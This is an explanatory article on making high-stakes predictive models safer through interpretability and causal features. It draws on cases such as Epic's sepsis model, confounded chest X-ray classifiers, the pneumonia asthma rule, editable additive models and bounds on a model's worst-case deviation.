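# Interpretable and Causal Predictive Models as Safety Tools in High-Stakes Decisions

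## Why can an accurate predictive model still be unsafe?

A predictive model is a rule that estimates an outcome (its label) from recorded facts about a case (its features). Hospitals use such models to flag patients who may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Lenders use them to estimate who will repay a loan, and employers use them to predict who will resign. Most come from supervised learning, in which a program searches for the rule that best fits past cases with known outcomes.

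A model can pass standard accuracy tests and still do harm once doctors, judges or loan officers act on its output. Researchers have proposed two remedies that change the model itself. One is to use models that people can read, and the other is to build models from features that influence the outcome, leaving out those that merely correlate with it. Both respond to a weakness in the basic formula by which programs learn from data.

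### Learning as the minimization of average loss

Write $X$ for the features of a case, $Y$ for its outcome and $h$ for the model, so that $h(X)$ is the prediction. A loss function $L$ puts a number on each mistake, for example the squared difference between prediction and outcome. The risk of the model is its expected loss:

$$R(h) = \mathbb{E}[L(h(X), Y)]$$

The expectation runs over cases with their true frequencies in the world, which nobody has. A developer has $m$ past cases, so the program looks for the $h$ with the lowest average loss on those:

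$$\hat{R}(h) = \frac{L(h(x_1), y_1) + L(h(x_2), y_2) + \dots + L(h(x_m), y_m)}{m}$$

This is empirical risk minimization, the founding principle of modern statistical machine learning. (Doctors also use "risk" for one patient's probability of a bad outcome, which is a different quantity.) Varshney (2016) recounts its justification in *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning*: the empirical risk converges to the true risk as $m$ grows, for all candidate rules at once. When there are few cases and the set of candidates is very flexible, the program can fit chance patterns in the sample, so developers restrict the candidates or penalize complexity. They also test the finished model on cases they held back.

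Those tests mostly use two measures. The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that the model ranks a random case with the outcome above a random case without it, counting ties as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 20% of the patients to whom it assigns a 20% chance of sepsis will have it. A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. For example, halving every predicted probability doesn't change the AUC, but a model that was well calibrated would then underestimate every risk by half.

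A person can read the actual decision rule of an interpretable model. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Safety and Teaming* (Varshney, 2022) gives a two-line rule for home-equity credit as an example. An applicant qualifies with at least 23 satisfactory accounts, an outside credit score of at least 70 and a revolving-debt burden of at most 63, or with fewer than 23 accounts, a score of at least 76 and a burden of at most 78. A black-box model has a rule that is too complex for a person to follow or that its owner withholds. After training, a separate method can produce explanations of a black-box model's output, called post hoc explanations.

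### What engineers mean by safety

In *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016) define safety as minimizing both risk and epistemic uncertainty for outcomes severe enough to count as harms. They wanted a definition that did not depend on the application, so they took one from the engineering literature that Möller and Hansson had developed for systems in general.

Under this definition, an unwanted outcome counts as a harm only above some threshold of severity, so a badly chosen film recommendation is not a safety matter. Risk applies when the probabilities are known and someone can calculate the expected harm. Epistemic uncertainty applies when the probabilities are unknown, or only partly known, because of missing knowledge that someone could in principle obtain. Some decision theorists reject this distinction and hold that probabilities can express all uncertainty,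 but Varshney and Alemzadeh keep it. The dispute matters little here, because even a theorist who assigns a probability to everything needs a basis for it, and an average over past cases provides no information about cases of a different kind.

Varshney argues that harm and uncertainty tend to occur together in practice, although they need not. A web portal that picks its top news story can learn from billions of clicks and run large experiments, and its mistakes matter little. In medical diagnosis, lending and prison sentencing, mistakes are grave, the data are often thin or unrepresentative, and a model may make only a few predictions. Varshney therefore argues that minimizing average loss is adequate for the portal but not for a hospital.

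The loss function $L$ can also miss harm that depends on who the person is, because it only compares a prediction with an outcome. Varshney and Alemzadeh describe a model for approving solar-panel loans to poor households in rural India. Using applicants' surnames improved its accuracy by a couple of percentage points but made its decisions less fair, because surnames in that region strongly indicate religion and caste. Dropping the surname does not guarantee fairness, since other features may correlate with it.

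### Three gaps between low average loss and safety

A model's training data may come from a different distribution than the cases it will be used on. As the training set grows, the empirical risk converges to the risk on the training distribution, so collecting more of the same data does not correct the mismatch. If developers know how the new cases differ, they can use standard corrections, such as giving more weight to the training cases that resemble them. Often nobody knows how the new cases differ, so these corrections cannot be applied. Held-out test data do not reveal the problem, because they come from the same source as the training data.

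Even a training set from the right distribution may contain almost no cases in some regions. Varshney and Alemzadeh, who worked on a model to predict which IBM employees would resign within six months, give the example of an employee in Australia who has gone 17 years without a promotion, with no similar employee in the data. The model's prediction for such a person comes from its inductive bias, which is how that type of model extends a pattern beyond the data. For example, a straight line keeps rising, while a decision tree goes flat. A gross error in that region barely changes the average loss because so few cases fall there.

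Finally, a deployed model is used on a finite number of cases, and its average loss on them can be far from its expected loss. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of error on each patient, independent of the others. A clinic that uses it on 20 patients should expect one error, but about one such clinic in thirteen will see three or more. Varshney concludes that if a model will serve only a handful of patients, its maximum error matters more than its average. This argument is sound, but the spread in the example follows from known probabilities, so it counts as risk, and making a model readable does not reduce it. The case for interpretable and causal models therefore has to rest on the other two arguments, about shifted distributions and empty regions.

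### Two failures

Both cases below began with a respectable AUC.

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained neural networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. The study used 158,323 images from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a hospital network in Indiana. A network trained on NIH and Mount Sinai images together had an AUC of 0.931 on held-out images from those two sites, but 0.815 on images from Indiana. Its AUC was also lower when the two sites were tested separately, at 0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for NIH.

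The explanation is that pneumonia was far more common in the Mount Sinai images (34.2%) than in the NIH images (1.2%). Ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image gives an AUC of 0.861 on the pooled data, even though this ranking uses no information about the lungs. The networks could also tell the hospitals apart. One trained to do so identified the source of more than 99.9% of the images from both. It detected the metal token that technicians place at the edge of the picture to mark left and right, but it did not need the token, since most regions of a typical NIH image were each enough to identify the source.

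To check that the networks relied on this, Zech and colleagues built training sets that differed only in how they divided the pneumonia cases between the two hospitals. When the hospitals had equal pneumonia rates, the AUC was 0.739 on the training hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When nearly all the cases came from Mount Sinai, it rose to 0.899 on the training hospitals and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. This is the most convincing part of the study because only the division of cases changed, though the Indiana figures are rough because that set held just 39 pneumonia images. The original pooled network still did better in Indiana than networks trained on either hospital alone, which scored 0.725 and 0.756, but its AUC of 0.931 did not predict how well it would do elsewhere.

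In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained two networks on NIH images and tested them on images from Stanford and Hanoi. The networks mostly still ranked images well. For one of them, the average AUC fell from 0.857 to 0.824 at Stanford and rose in Hanoi, probably because the labels there were cleaner. But the cut-off scores for flagging a condition no longer worked reliably. The same network's sensitivity for edema (the share of true cases it flagged) fell from 0.424 at the NIH to 0.008 at Stanford, or about one case in 121, although its AUC for edema there was still above 0.82. A hospital that checked only the AUC would have missed this failure.

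Newer systems also retain traces of an image's source. In *What Do Medical Vision-Language Models Learn in Radiology?*, Bouaziz, Chebouba and Himeur (2026) recovered proxies for an image's origin from models that pair X-rays with text, though the proxies were based on file metadata, not verified hospital names. *Deceptive bias measurement in deep learning* reports that, for lung-cancer slides, adding one cancer type from a medical center to the training data reduced errors on that type but increased them on the other type from the same center. This would be expected if the model were using the center's artifacts to predict the diagnosis.

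In 2018 Epic Systems, a large American vendor of health-record software, released a model that uses tabular data to score hospital patients for sepsis every 15 minutes. Its developers had built it on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model*. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it, and Epic reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63. At the alert threshold they studied, the model missed 1,709 of 2,552 patients with sepsis (67%) while raising alerts on 18% of all hospitalizations.

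Much of the gap came from how Epic labeled sepsis. Karandeep Singh, who co-wrote the study, explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. The model therefore learned to predict when clinicians would act, and clinicians miss sepsis. Singh adds that Epic's analysis was not wrong but defined the outcome differently. The first version of the model also used antibiotics as a predictor, so some of its alerts came after treatment had begun. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors’* (2024) reports that, in a follow-up, the model did no better than chance on data from before any test or treatment.

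Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, trained on each hospital system's own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested both versions at four American health systems. The new version had AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. For the new version, the cut-off score that caught 60% of sepsis cases ranged from 14 at one system to 37 at another, and between 13% and 26% of the flags at that cut-off were correct. More than 100 organizations were still using the original version in August 2025. Results also still depend on the choice of label. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, found that the second version's AUC ranged from 0.85 to 0.94 depending on which of three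 standard definitions of sepsis they used. They also warn that a score of 60 does not mean a 60% chance of sepsis.

Epic's second version is better than the first but much harder to interpret, which is awkward for advocates of simple models. The first version was a penalized logistic regression, essentially a weighted sum of features, which people can often read. It was a black box only because Epic kept it proprietary. The second is an ensemble of many decision trees. But Epic also changed the label and began training the model locally, so we cannot tell from comparing the two versions what the added complexity contributed.

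### Four ways to make a system safer

Engineers have four broad strategies against harm, and Varshney and Alemzadeh find a counterpart in machine learning for each.

Inherently safe design removes a hazard from the system instead of controlling it. For example, filling an airship with helium instead of hydrogen removes the hazard of a flammable gas. Some researchers count using interpretable models and excluding non-causal features as inherently safe design.

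Safety reserves make a system stronger than its expected load requires, as with hurricane-resistant windows. For a model, let $\theta$ stand for whatever nobody knows about future cases, such as how common the disease will be at the next hospital, and let $R^*(\theta)$ be the lowest risk any model could reach if $\theta$ were known. A developer can then choose the $h$ that minimizes

$$\max_{\theta}\,\bigl(R(h,\theta) - R^*(\theta)\bigr)$$

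The resulting model may perform slightly worse than it could at the most likely hospital, but there is a limit on how badly it can perform at any hospital within the range of $\theta$ that the developer considered.

A system with safe fail stays safe when it stops working. For example, a dead man's switch halts a train if the driver lets go. Similarly, a predictive model can decline to predict when its confidence is low and pass the case to a person. It usually does this when a case is close to the decision boundary, the line between predicting one outcome and the other. But distance from the boundary is an unreliable measure of confidence in regions without data, where a case can lie far from the boundary, and so look certain, only because of how the model extrapolates. Varshney and Alemzadeh advise sending cases with rare combinations of features to a person regardless of the model's confidence.

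Procedural safeguards are measures outside the system's core function, such as audits, training and posted warnings. In machine learning, one example is publishing the training data so that outsiders can look for problems.

### The claim about readable and causal models

The argument for inherently safe design is that training data contain quirks that predict the outcome now but will not do so later. A complex model will use these quirks because they lower its average loss, and nobody can tell in advance how it will behave when they vanish. People who can read the model can find and remove quirks, and developers can keep many out by using only features that causally influence the outcome. Varshney and Alemzadeh argue that post hoc explanation of a black box does not qualify as inherently safe design, because the explanation is not the rule that produces the predictions.

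Their own evidence is the IBM resignation model. The team insisted on decision trees converted into rules. When they read the rules, they found that a few predictive features traced back to contracts that required employees of an acquired company to stay for a fixed period. That pattern would have looked good on held-out data from the same years, but it was about to expire. Causality also mattered because IBM meant to act on the predictions, for instance by raising salaries, and changing a feature that is only correlated with resignation would not make employees more likely to stay.

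Leaving a feature out fits the helium comparison better than readability does, because it removes something from the system. With readability, somebody still has to read the rules, recognize the quirk and delete it, so it is closer to inspection and its value depends on the reader.

The sepsis model illustrates the possible benefits and limits of each remedy. An outsider with access to the first version's formula could have seen antibiotics among the predictors and objected. A causal criterion would have excluded antibiotics, since ordering them does not cause sepsis. Applied strictly, though, it would also exclude signs of organ failure, which are effects of sepsis and among the main things doctors use to diagnose it. Neither remedy would have fixed a label drawn from billing codes. The X-ray model had no single predictor to remove, because features that identified the hospital were spread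 across most of the image.

Requiring a model to be interpretable or causal can make it less accurate. The formula for average loss includes neither property, so a developer has to impose them as constraints, and a constrained search can end with a higher loss than an unconstrained one. Varshney and Alemzadeh accept that accuracy may fall on data resembling the training set, but argue that the model is still safer because it has less epistemic uncertainty. They don't report how much accuracy the IBM model lost by using readable rules, or how much harm those rules prevented.

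## How does reading a model reveal a dangerous pattern?

The best-known case of catching a dangerous pattern by reading a model comes from pneumonia care. In the mid-1990s, a research group led from the University of Pittsburgh wanted to identify pneumonia patients whom doctors could safely treat at home. *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005) reports that hospital care cost 18 to 28 times as much as outpatient care. People with mild cases are also usually more comfortable at home. The plan was to predict each patient's probability of death, admit those at high risk and send the rest home with antibiotics.

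### The asthma rule

The group's larger dataset covered 14,199 adults treated for pneumonia at 78 American hospitals in 1987 and 1988. Of these, 1,542 (10.9%) died. Clinicians chose 46 features that might bear on survival, including age, other illnesses, blood tests and X-ray findings. In *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997) trained eight kinds of model on 9,847 of the patients and tested them on the other 4,352. When each model had to pick the same share of patients as likely survivors, their error rates were all within one percentage point of each other.

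Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) report in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that neural networks had a higher AUC than logistic regression, by about 0.02 on these data and by 0.09 (0.86 versus 0.77) on the project's other dataset. These results made the networks strong candidates for a clinical trial.

But another method in the project produced if-then rules, and according to one of them, pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying than pneumonia patients in general. The pattern was real because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that fewer of them died. Without that treatment, their risk would have been much higher than other patients'. A model that used this pattern to guide admissions would have classified patients with asthma as low-risk and sent them home without the care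 they needed.

The researchers knew they could repair the neural network by retraining it without the asthma patients, dropping the asthma feature, or relabeling every asthma patient as a death. They rejected it anyway because they could not tell what else it had learned. If pregnant women with pneumonia also received aggressive treatment, for example, the network might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk, and nobody would have known. The researchers used logistic regression instead. It had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but a person could find the weight on asthma and change it.

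This episode is well known, but the published record of it is thin. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) lists asthma among the features, but the two sample rules it prints concern other features. The story of the asthma rule comes from Caruana, who worked on the project, and his co-authors two decades later. They give no figures for how many asthma patients went to intensive care, and they report no test showing that the neural network had learned the pattern. The group inferred that it had because a less accurate method had learned it, and that inference is probably right.

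Ambrosino and colleagues warned that all their data came from hospital patients, so they had to assume that patients with a low risk of dying in hospital would do as well at home. At one setting, their rules labeled 1,521 of the 4,352 test patients as low risk, and 15 of those died, which met the clinicians' target death rate of about 1%. But hospitals had treated all 1,521, so the test could not show how many would have died at home.

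### How an additive model makes a prediction

For their 2015 paper, Caruana and colleagues returned to the same 14,199 patients with a type of model that they hoped would be both accurate and readable. A generalized additive model (GAM) has one curve per feature, called a shape function, and adds up the heights of the curves at the patient's values. Their version also has terms for selected pairs of features:

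$$g(\mathbb{E}[Y]) = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{i<j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

Here $\beta_0$ is a baseline score, $f_j$ is the curve for feature $j$, and $f_{ij}$ is a surface that people can read as a heat map. The link function $g$ converts the expected outcome to a scale on which contributions add up. For a yes-or-no outcome with probability $p$, this scale is usually the log odds:

$$g(p) = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

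A probability of 50% corresponds to a score of 0, and 10% to a score of about −2.2. Adding 1 to the score multiplies the odds by about 2.7. Logistic regression is the special case where every curve is a straight line and there are no pair terms. A straight line cannot represent how risk changes with a feature like body temperature, where both extremes are dangerous, unless someone first divides it into ranges.

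Boosted decision trees are a common way to fit the curves. Hsiao, Kumar and Rathje (2026), in *Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions*, describe the procedure for the explainable boosting machine, an open-source version of this model:

1. Every case starts with the same score, the log odds of the outcome in the training data.
2. The program fits a tiny decision tree to the remaining errors, using only one feature, and adds a small fraction of the tree's output to the score (1% in their settings).
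3. It does the same for the next feature and keeps cycling through all of them, up to 5,000 times, but stops early if predictions on held-out cases no longer improve.
4. It adds up all the trees for each feature. Since each tree used only that feature, the sum is a single curve made of flat steps.
5. It checks which pairs of features best account for the errors that remain, and fits terms for the top few in the same way.
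6. It shifts each term so that its average over the training cases is zero, and adjusts the baseline to compensate.

Caruana and colleagues also repeated the fit on 100 random resamples of the data and averaged the results, which reduces noise and gives each curve error bars. Their pneumonia model had 56 terms, 46 for single features and 10 for pairs of features, out of 1,035 possible pairs. They compared their method with others on the pneumonia task and on a much larger one, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days of leaving.

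| Model | AUC, pneumonia death | AUC, 30-day readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Additive model, single features only | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |
| Random forest | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| Boosted trees (LogitBoost) | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |

The pneumonia differences are small, and part of the additive model's lead over logistic regression comes from a difference in inputs. The logistic regression used clinician-defined ranges for age and laboratory values, and the additive model lost about 0.01 with the same ranges. Still, on these two tasks the readable model ranked patients at least about as well as the random forest and boosted trees.

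### What the curves showed

The additive model also learned the asthma pattern. *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* (Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues, 2025) later fitted additive models to the same database and estimated the effect of asthma as a 20% reduction in the odds of death.

For example, suppose a patient would have a 10% risk of death without asthma. The odds are 0.10/0.90, or 0.111. An odds ratio of 0.8 for asthma lowers them to 0.089, which is a probability of about 8.2%. If the hospital admits patients with a predicted risk of at least 9%, it would send this patient home but admit the same patient without asthma.

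In an additive model, a developer can fix this by setting the asthma term to zero. This doesn't change the average score of the training patients, because the term averages zero over them. The patient's predicted risk returns to just under 10%, and the hospital admits them. Alternatively, an expert can redraw the term so that asthma raises risk, but they must decide by how much. If asthma doubled the odds of death among patients treated at home, this patient's risk there would be 18%, and deleting the term would still leave the prediction far too low. The doctor needs to know the patient's risk without the special treatment, which these data do not directly record.

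Caruana and colleagues found two more patterns of this kind that the 1990s project had missed. A history of chest pain lowered the predicted risk, and so did chronic lung disease. The researchers suspect that these patients also receive earlier and more aggressive care. Lengerich and colleagues put the reductions in the odds at more than 30% and 18%, respectively. These two patterns are better evidence for reading models than the asthma rule, because they confirm the 1990s researchers' worry that the data held other problems nobody had noticed.

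The curves also revealed a flaw in the data. Predicted risk was oddly flat for heart rates between 40 and 120 beats per minute, and no patient had a recorded rate in that range. The company that compiled the database had entered normal values as zero. As Cooper and colleagues noted in 1997, it had also entered missing values as zero, so nobody can tell the two apart.

Testing on held-out data would not have exposed the asthma or chest-pain patterns, because a model that uses them scores better on such data. In the 2022 talk *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana adds that whether the pneumonia model is correct depends on its use. The original model is fine for a health insurer that wants to know what will happen to patients under their usual care, but it needs repair before a doctor uses it to decide on treatment.

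### Round numbers and extreme values

Asthma is a yes-or-no feature, so a reader only had to notice that its effect had the wrong sign. Treatment can also distort the curves of continuous features, and Lengerich and colleagues developed statistical tests to detect these distortions automatically.

Doctors often use round-number thresholds to decide whom to treat. Suppose untreated risk rises smoothly with some blood measurement, and doctors treat everyone above a fixed threshold. If the treatment works and the threshold is too high, observed risk climbs up to the threshold and then drops suddenly. If doctors follow the threshold only loosely, observed risk peaks and then declines gradually. Lengerich and colleagues reproduced both shapes in simulations.

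Their test for jumps takes a step in the curve $f$ and builds an alternative curve $\tilde f$ that replaces the step with a straight line between its neighbors. The test statistic compares how well the two curves fit the observed outcomes:

$$T = \log P(Y \mid X, f) - \log P(Y \mid X, \tilde f)$$

A large positive $T$ means that a jump fits better than a gradual change. The test for reversals calculates the slope around each step and uses changepoint detection, a standard method, to find where the slope changes sign. It searches only for peaks, because a valley usually marks a healthy range. Both tests use resampling to provide confidence intervals.

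In the pneumonia data, risk rose abruptly when systolic blood pressure fell below 80 mmHg. But risk fell when creatinine, a waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail, exceeded 5 mg/dL, even though that level indicates advanced kidney dysfunction.

Lengerich and colleagues then compared three successive versions of MIMIC, a collection of intensive care records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, with 24,509, 27,349 and 76,540 hospitalizations. Some artifacts had faded by the newest version. In the oldest, risk rose steeply as blood urea nitrogen, another marker of kidney function, went from 20 to 35 mg/dL, but in the newest the measurement had little effect. Jumps in risk at ages 50, 55 and 60 had also smoothed out, while one at 80 remained.

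The sodium artifact persisted in all three versions. Mortality rose as blood sodium climbed above the healthy range of 135 to 145 mEq/L, but began to fall at 150, and patients above 155 died less often than patients at 145. In the newest data, use of water and electrolyte replacement increased around the same threshold. The creatinine artifact had grown stronger. Risk peaked between 3 and 5 mg/dL and then fell sharply, and use of continuous dialysis jumped at 3 and again at 6. A model that ranked patients by these curves could divert care from people with severe sodium or kidney problems to people with moderate ones.

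The treatment records make this explanation more convincing than it is for asthma, where the published accounts give no such figures. They don't prove it, because some patients with very high creatinine have been on dialysis for years and may differ from patients whose kidneys have just failed. Lengerich and colleagues say that establishing the cause would take prospective studies. They also suggest that extending the treatments to patients with moderately high creatinine might save lives, but the curves alone cannot support that. The exact cause may not matter much to someone checking a model before use, because a predicted risk that falls as kidney function worsens is reason enough to stop and investigate.

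### Editing a curve

Wang, Kale and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability, Then What?*, built a tool called GAM Changer that lets people reshape the curves of an additive model on screen. With a physician, they removed the effect of asthma from the pneumonia model and flattened its age curve above 100, where predicted risk had dropped to the level of patients some 30 years younger. The age edit lowered accuracy by 0.0004. They also smoothed a sudden rise in risk between ages 86 and 87, because the jump could cause slightly younger patients to miss care.

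They edited a second model, which used 26,564 records to predict sepsis in children. The physician removed dips in the temperature curve and raised the predicted risk for children with very low blood pressure. Some of those low readings were probably measurement errors, but the physician preferred false alarms to missed cases. The label was a harder problem. It recorded whether a child had received treatment for sepsis, so, as with Epic's sepsis model, it partly reflected what clinicians noticed, and editing a curve does not change that.

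Editing a model can reduce its performance by much more than 0.0004. Hsiao and colleagues trained an explainable boosting machine on 7,291 sites from the 2011 earthquake in Christchurch, New Zealand, to predict lateral spreading, the sideways sliding of the ground. The model learned that groundwater less than 0.7 meters deep lowers the risk. This contradicts physics, since shallow groundwater leaves more soil saturated and liable to liquefy. Only 21 training sites had groundwater this shallow, and 2 of them had spread.

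Hsiao and colleagues replaced the curves for groundwater depth and shaking with smooth ones that move only in the expected direction, and the curve for distance to the river with a single step. They also overwrote parts of three pair terms. On test data, accuracy fell from 0.80 to 0.75 and AUC from 0.88 to 0.80. False positives rose from 6.9% to 12.2% of sites, while false negatives barely changed. At one site near the river, the original model correctly predicted no spreading, but the edited model predicted spreading. Hsiao and colleagues argue that the edited model's reasoning there was physically sound.

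Their defense is only partly convincing. They think that a missing feature, such as soil type, kept the ground in place at the shallow-groundwater sites. If so, the original model had learned something true about those parts of Christchurch, and the edit removed it. In a city with different soil, the original pattern could be badly wrong and the edited model could do better. The test sites all came from the same earthquake, so the results cannot show which model is safer elsewhere. More generally, removing a pattern usually lowers accuracy on test data from the same source, whether the pattern is real or an artifact of the training data.

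An edit depends on what the editor believes. Wang and colleagues asked seven data scientists to try their tool, GAM Changer, on a loan model that gave applicants with almost no debt a lower predicted chance of repaying than those with a little. Five said this made sense, because people with no debt may have little experience with loans. Two of the five raised the score for low-debt applicants anyway, one to make the score move in only one direction as debt increased and the other to avoid punishing people for having no debt. A third wanted to ask finance experts first, and a fourth left the trend alone. GAM Changer records every edit and shows its effect on subgroups, but Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this does not stop users from adding harmful bias or deliberately manipulating predictions.

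### When the effect is in another curve

Deleting a term removes a pattern only if that term contains all of it. If two features are nearly identical, such as a diagnosis of asthma and a prescription for an inhaler, the program will tend to split the effect between them because it cycles through the features in small steps. Deleting the asthma term would then remove only about half of the effect. Pair terms can also hold part of an effect, so Hsiao and colleagues had to edit those too.

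Dropping the feature before training can be worse. In a linear model, leaving out asthma changes the weight on wheezing from $\beta_w$ to

$$\beta_w + \beta_a \delta$$

where $\beta_a$ is the weight that asthma would have had and $\delta$ is how much more common asthma is among patients who wheeze, other features being equal. With an odds ratio of 0.8, $\beta_a$ is about −0.22. If $\delta$ is 0.5, wheezing takes on −0.11 of the asthma effect, and nobody reading the model would know where it came from. Additive models behave similarly. Caruana therefore advises developers to keep suspect features in the model during training, let it become as biased as it can, and only then delete or edit the terms.

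Some features in the pneumonia data overlap. One of the 46 features is the number of diseases a patient has from a list of ten that includes asthma, and each of the ten also has its own term. A developer could add 0.3 to each disease's score and subtract 0.3 per disease from the curve for the count. Every prediction would stay the same, but the asthma effect would change from −0.22 to +0.08, and a reader would see nothing wrong. Lengerich and colleagues report that the asthma effect appears regardless of the type of model, so in practice the fitting methods seem to agree. But the same predictions can come from curves that look harmless or alarming, so a reader has to consider related terms together.

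Curves also move when developers retrain a model on newer data. Côté and Côté (2026), in *Quantifying structural stability of transparent models for general insurance pricing*, measure this by averaging the squared distance between the old and new curves over $n$ cases:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_j \left(f_j^{\text{new}}(x_{ij}) - f_j^{\text{old}}(x_{ij})\right)^2$$

On a car insurance dataset with 163,212 policyholders, simple models with straight-line effects were the most stable, and explainable boosting machines were more stable than additive models with smooth curves. Much of the change occurred where data were sparse, such as among very old vehicles. The boosting machines also include terms for pairs of features, and many of their largest changes came from pair terms that appeared in only one version of the model. Changes in different curves sometimes canceled out, so predictions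 could stay nearly the same while the explanation changed.

Starting the new model from the old one's predictions roughly halved this movement in eight of nine tests, with little loss of accuracy. But it would not reliably preserve an edit. If a hospital deleted the asthma term and then updated the model this way, the new records would still show asthma patients surviving more often than predicted, and the update would tend to restore the effect, so someone has to read the curves and repeat the edits after each retraining.

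Error bars help a reader decide whether a bump is noise. Computing them normally requires many rounds of resampling, but *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines* (Fang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) derives a method that needs less computation and has theoretical guarantees. The asthma effect was not noise, however, and more data of the same kind would only have narrowed the error bars around it.

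Errors are also harder to find in a model with many terms. The readmission model had more than 4,000, and Caruana and colleagues did not try to review them all. For each of three patients, they examined the six terms that contributed most to the predicted risk. That can explain a prediction to a doctor, but it is a poor way to find errors that affect other patients.

Even in a short model, a dangerous pattern can go unnoticed if it looks right. People noticed the asthma effect because it had the wrong sign. Suppose that another disease triples the odds of death without special care, but hospitals treat it so well that the odds in the data are only 1.3 times as high. For a patient who would otherwise have a 10% risk, the model predicts 12.6%, although the risk without special care is 25%. The model still shows the disease raising the risk, as any doctor would expect, so nobody has a reason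 to edit it.

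## Can a model's worst behaviour be bounded before it is used?

Reading a model catches a fault only if somebody notices that a curve looks wrong. A program can do part of this checking by searching all the inputs a model might receive for the one where it behaves worst. *On the Safety of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Wei, Nair and colleagues, 2022) proposed such a search to make more precise the claim that readable models are safer. Varshney, a co-author, had previously argued for that claim with Alemzadeh.

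### The largest departure from a trusted model

The method compares the model under assessment, $f$, with a reference model, $f_0$, that people already trust. The program looks for the input where the two disagree most:

$$\max_{x \in \mathcal{C}} D(f(x), f_0(x))$$

$D$ is the deviation measure, which is zero when the two outputs agree and increases with the difference between them. For yes-or-no outcomes, Wei and colleagues use the absolute difference between the predicted probabilities. $\mathcal{C}$ is the certification set, which should contain every input the model could conceivably receive. For example, it should include a body temperature of 27°C even if no patient in the training data was that cold, because a severely hypothermic patient could still arrive. A region without training cases barely affects the average loss, but here it counts as much as any other region.

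The reference could be an established formula, such as the FICO credit score, or a small decision tree that engineers have checked. It could also be an older version of the same model. In the United States, a company that updates an approved medical device must either seek new approval or show that the update is substantially equivalent, and a small maximum deviation from the approved version would be evidence of equivalence. The simplest reference is a constant, such as the average prediction.

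If there are few features, the certification set can cover the full range of each one. Otherwise, Wei and colleagues build the set by combining boxes around the known cases. Within each box, every numeric feature can vary by up to $r$ standard deviations from its value in that case. If $r$ is zero, the set contains only the known cases, and evaluating the model on them is ordinary testing.

### Why simple structure makes the search easy

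The largest value of $D$ is easiest to find when the model and the reference are both decision trees. Each leaf of a tree covers a box in the space of features and gives one prediction for everything inside it. The program finds all pairs of leaves, one from each tree, that overlap within the certification set, and calculates $D$ once per pair. The largest of these values is the exact maximum. A 20-leaf tree and an 8-leaf reference have at most 160 such pairs.

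An additive model, which sums one curve per feature, is nearly as easy if it has no pair terms. As long as the certification set allows every combination of feature values, the program can search each curve separately:

$$\max_{x} \sum_j f_j(x_j) = \sum_j \max_{x_j} f_j(x_j)$$

The program finds the minimum score in the same way. Because a higher score always means a higher probability, the probability must deviate most from a constant at either the minimum or the maximum score. With 20 features and 10 steps per curve, the program looks up 200 heights instead of testing $10^{20}$ combinations.

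Suppose a model has a baseline of 0 and two terms, which range over [−1, 2] and [−0.5, 1.5] in log odds. The total score lies between −1.5 and 3.5, which correspond to these probabilities:

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{1.5}} \approx 0.18 \qquad\qquad \frac{1}{1+e^{-3.5}} \approx 0.97$$

If the reference always predicts 0.5, the deviations at the two ends are about 0.32 and 0.47, so the model's prediction deviates from the reference by at most about 0.47 on any input in the certification set.

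If the reference is a tree, the program repeats this calculation within each leaf. Suppose one leaf predicts 0.3 and the first term ranges only from −1 to 0 there. The model's probability in that leaf then lies between 0.18 and 0.82, so the largest deviation from the leaf's prediction is 0.52.

Pair terms complicate this because the values that maximize a pair term may not maximize the single-feature curves. Adding the highest points of all the terms still gives a valid upper limit, but that limit may be higher than any output the model can produce. Wei and colleagues left pair terms out of the additive models they tested.

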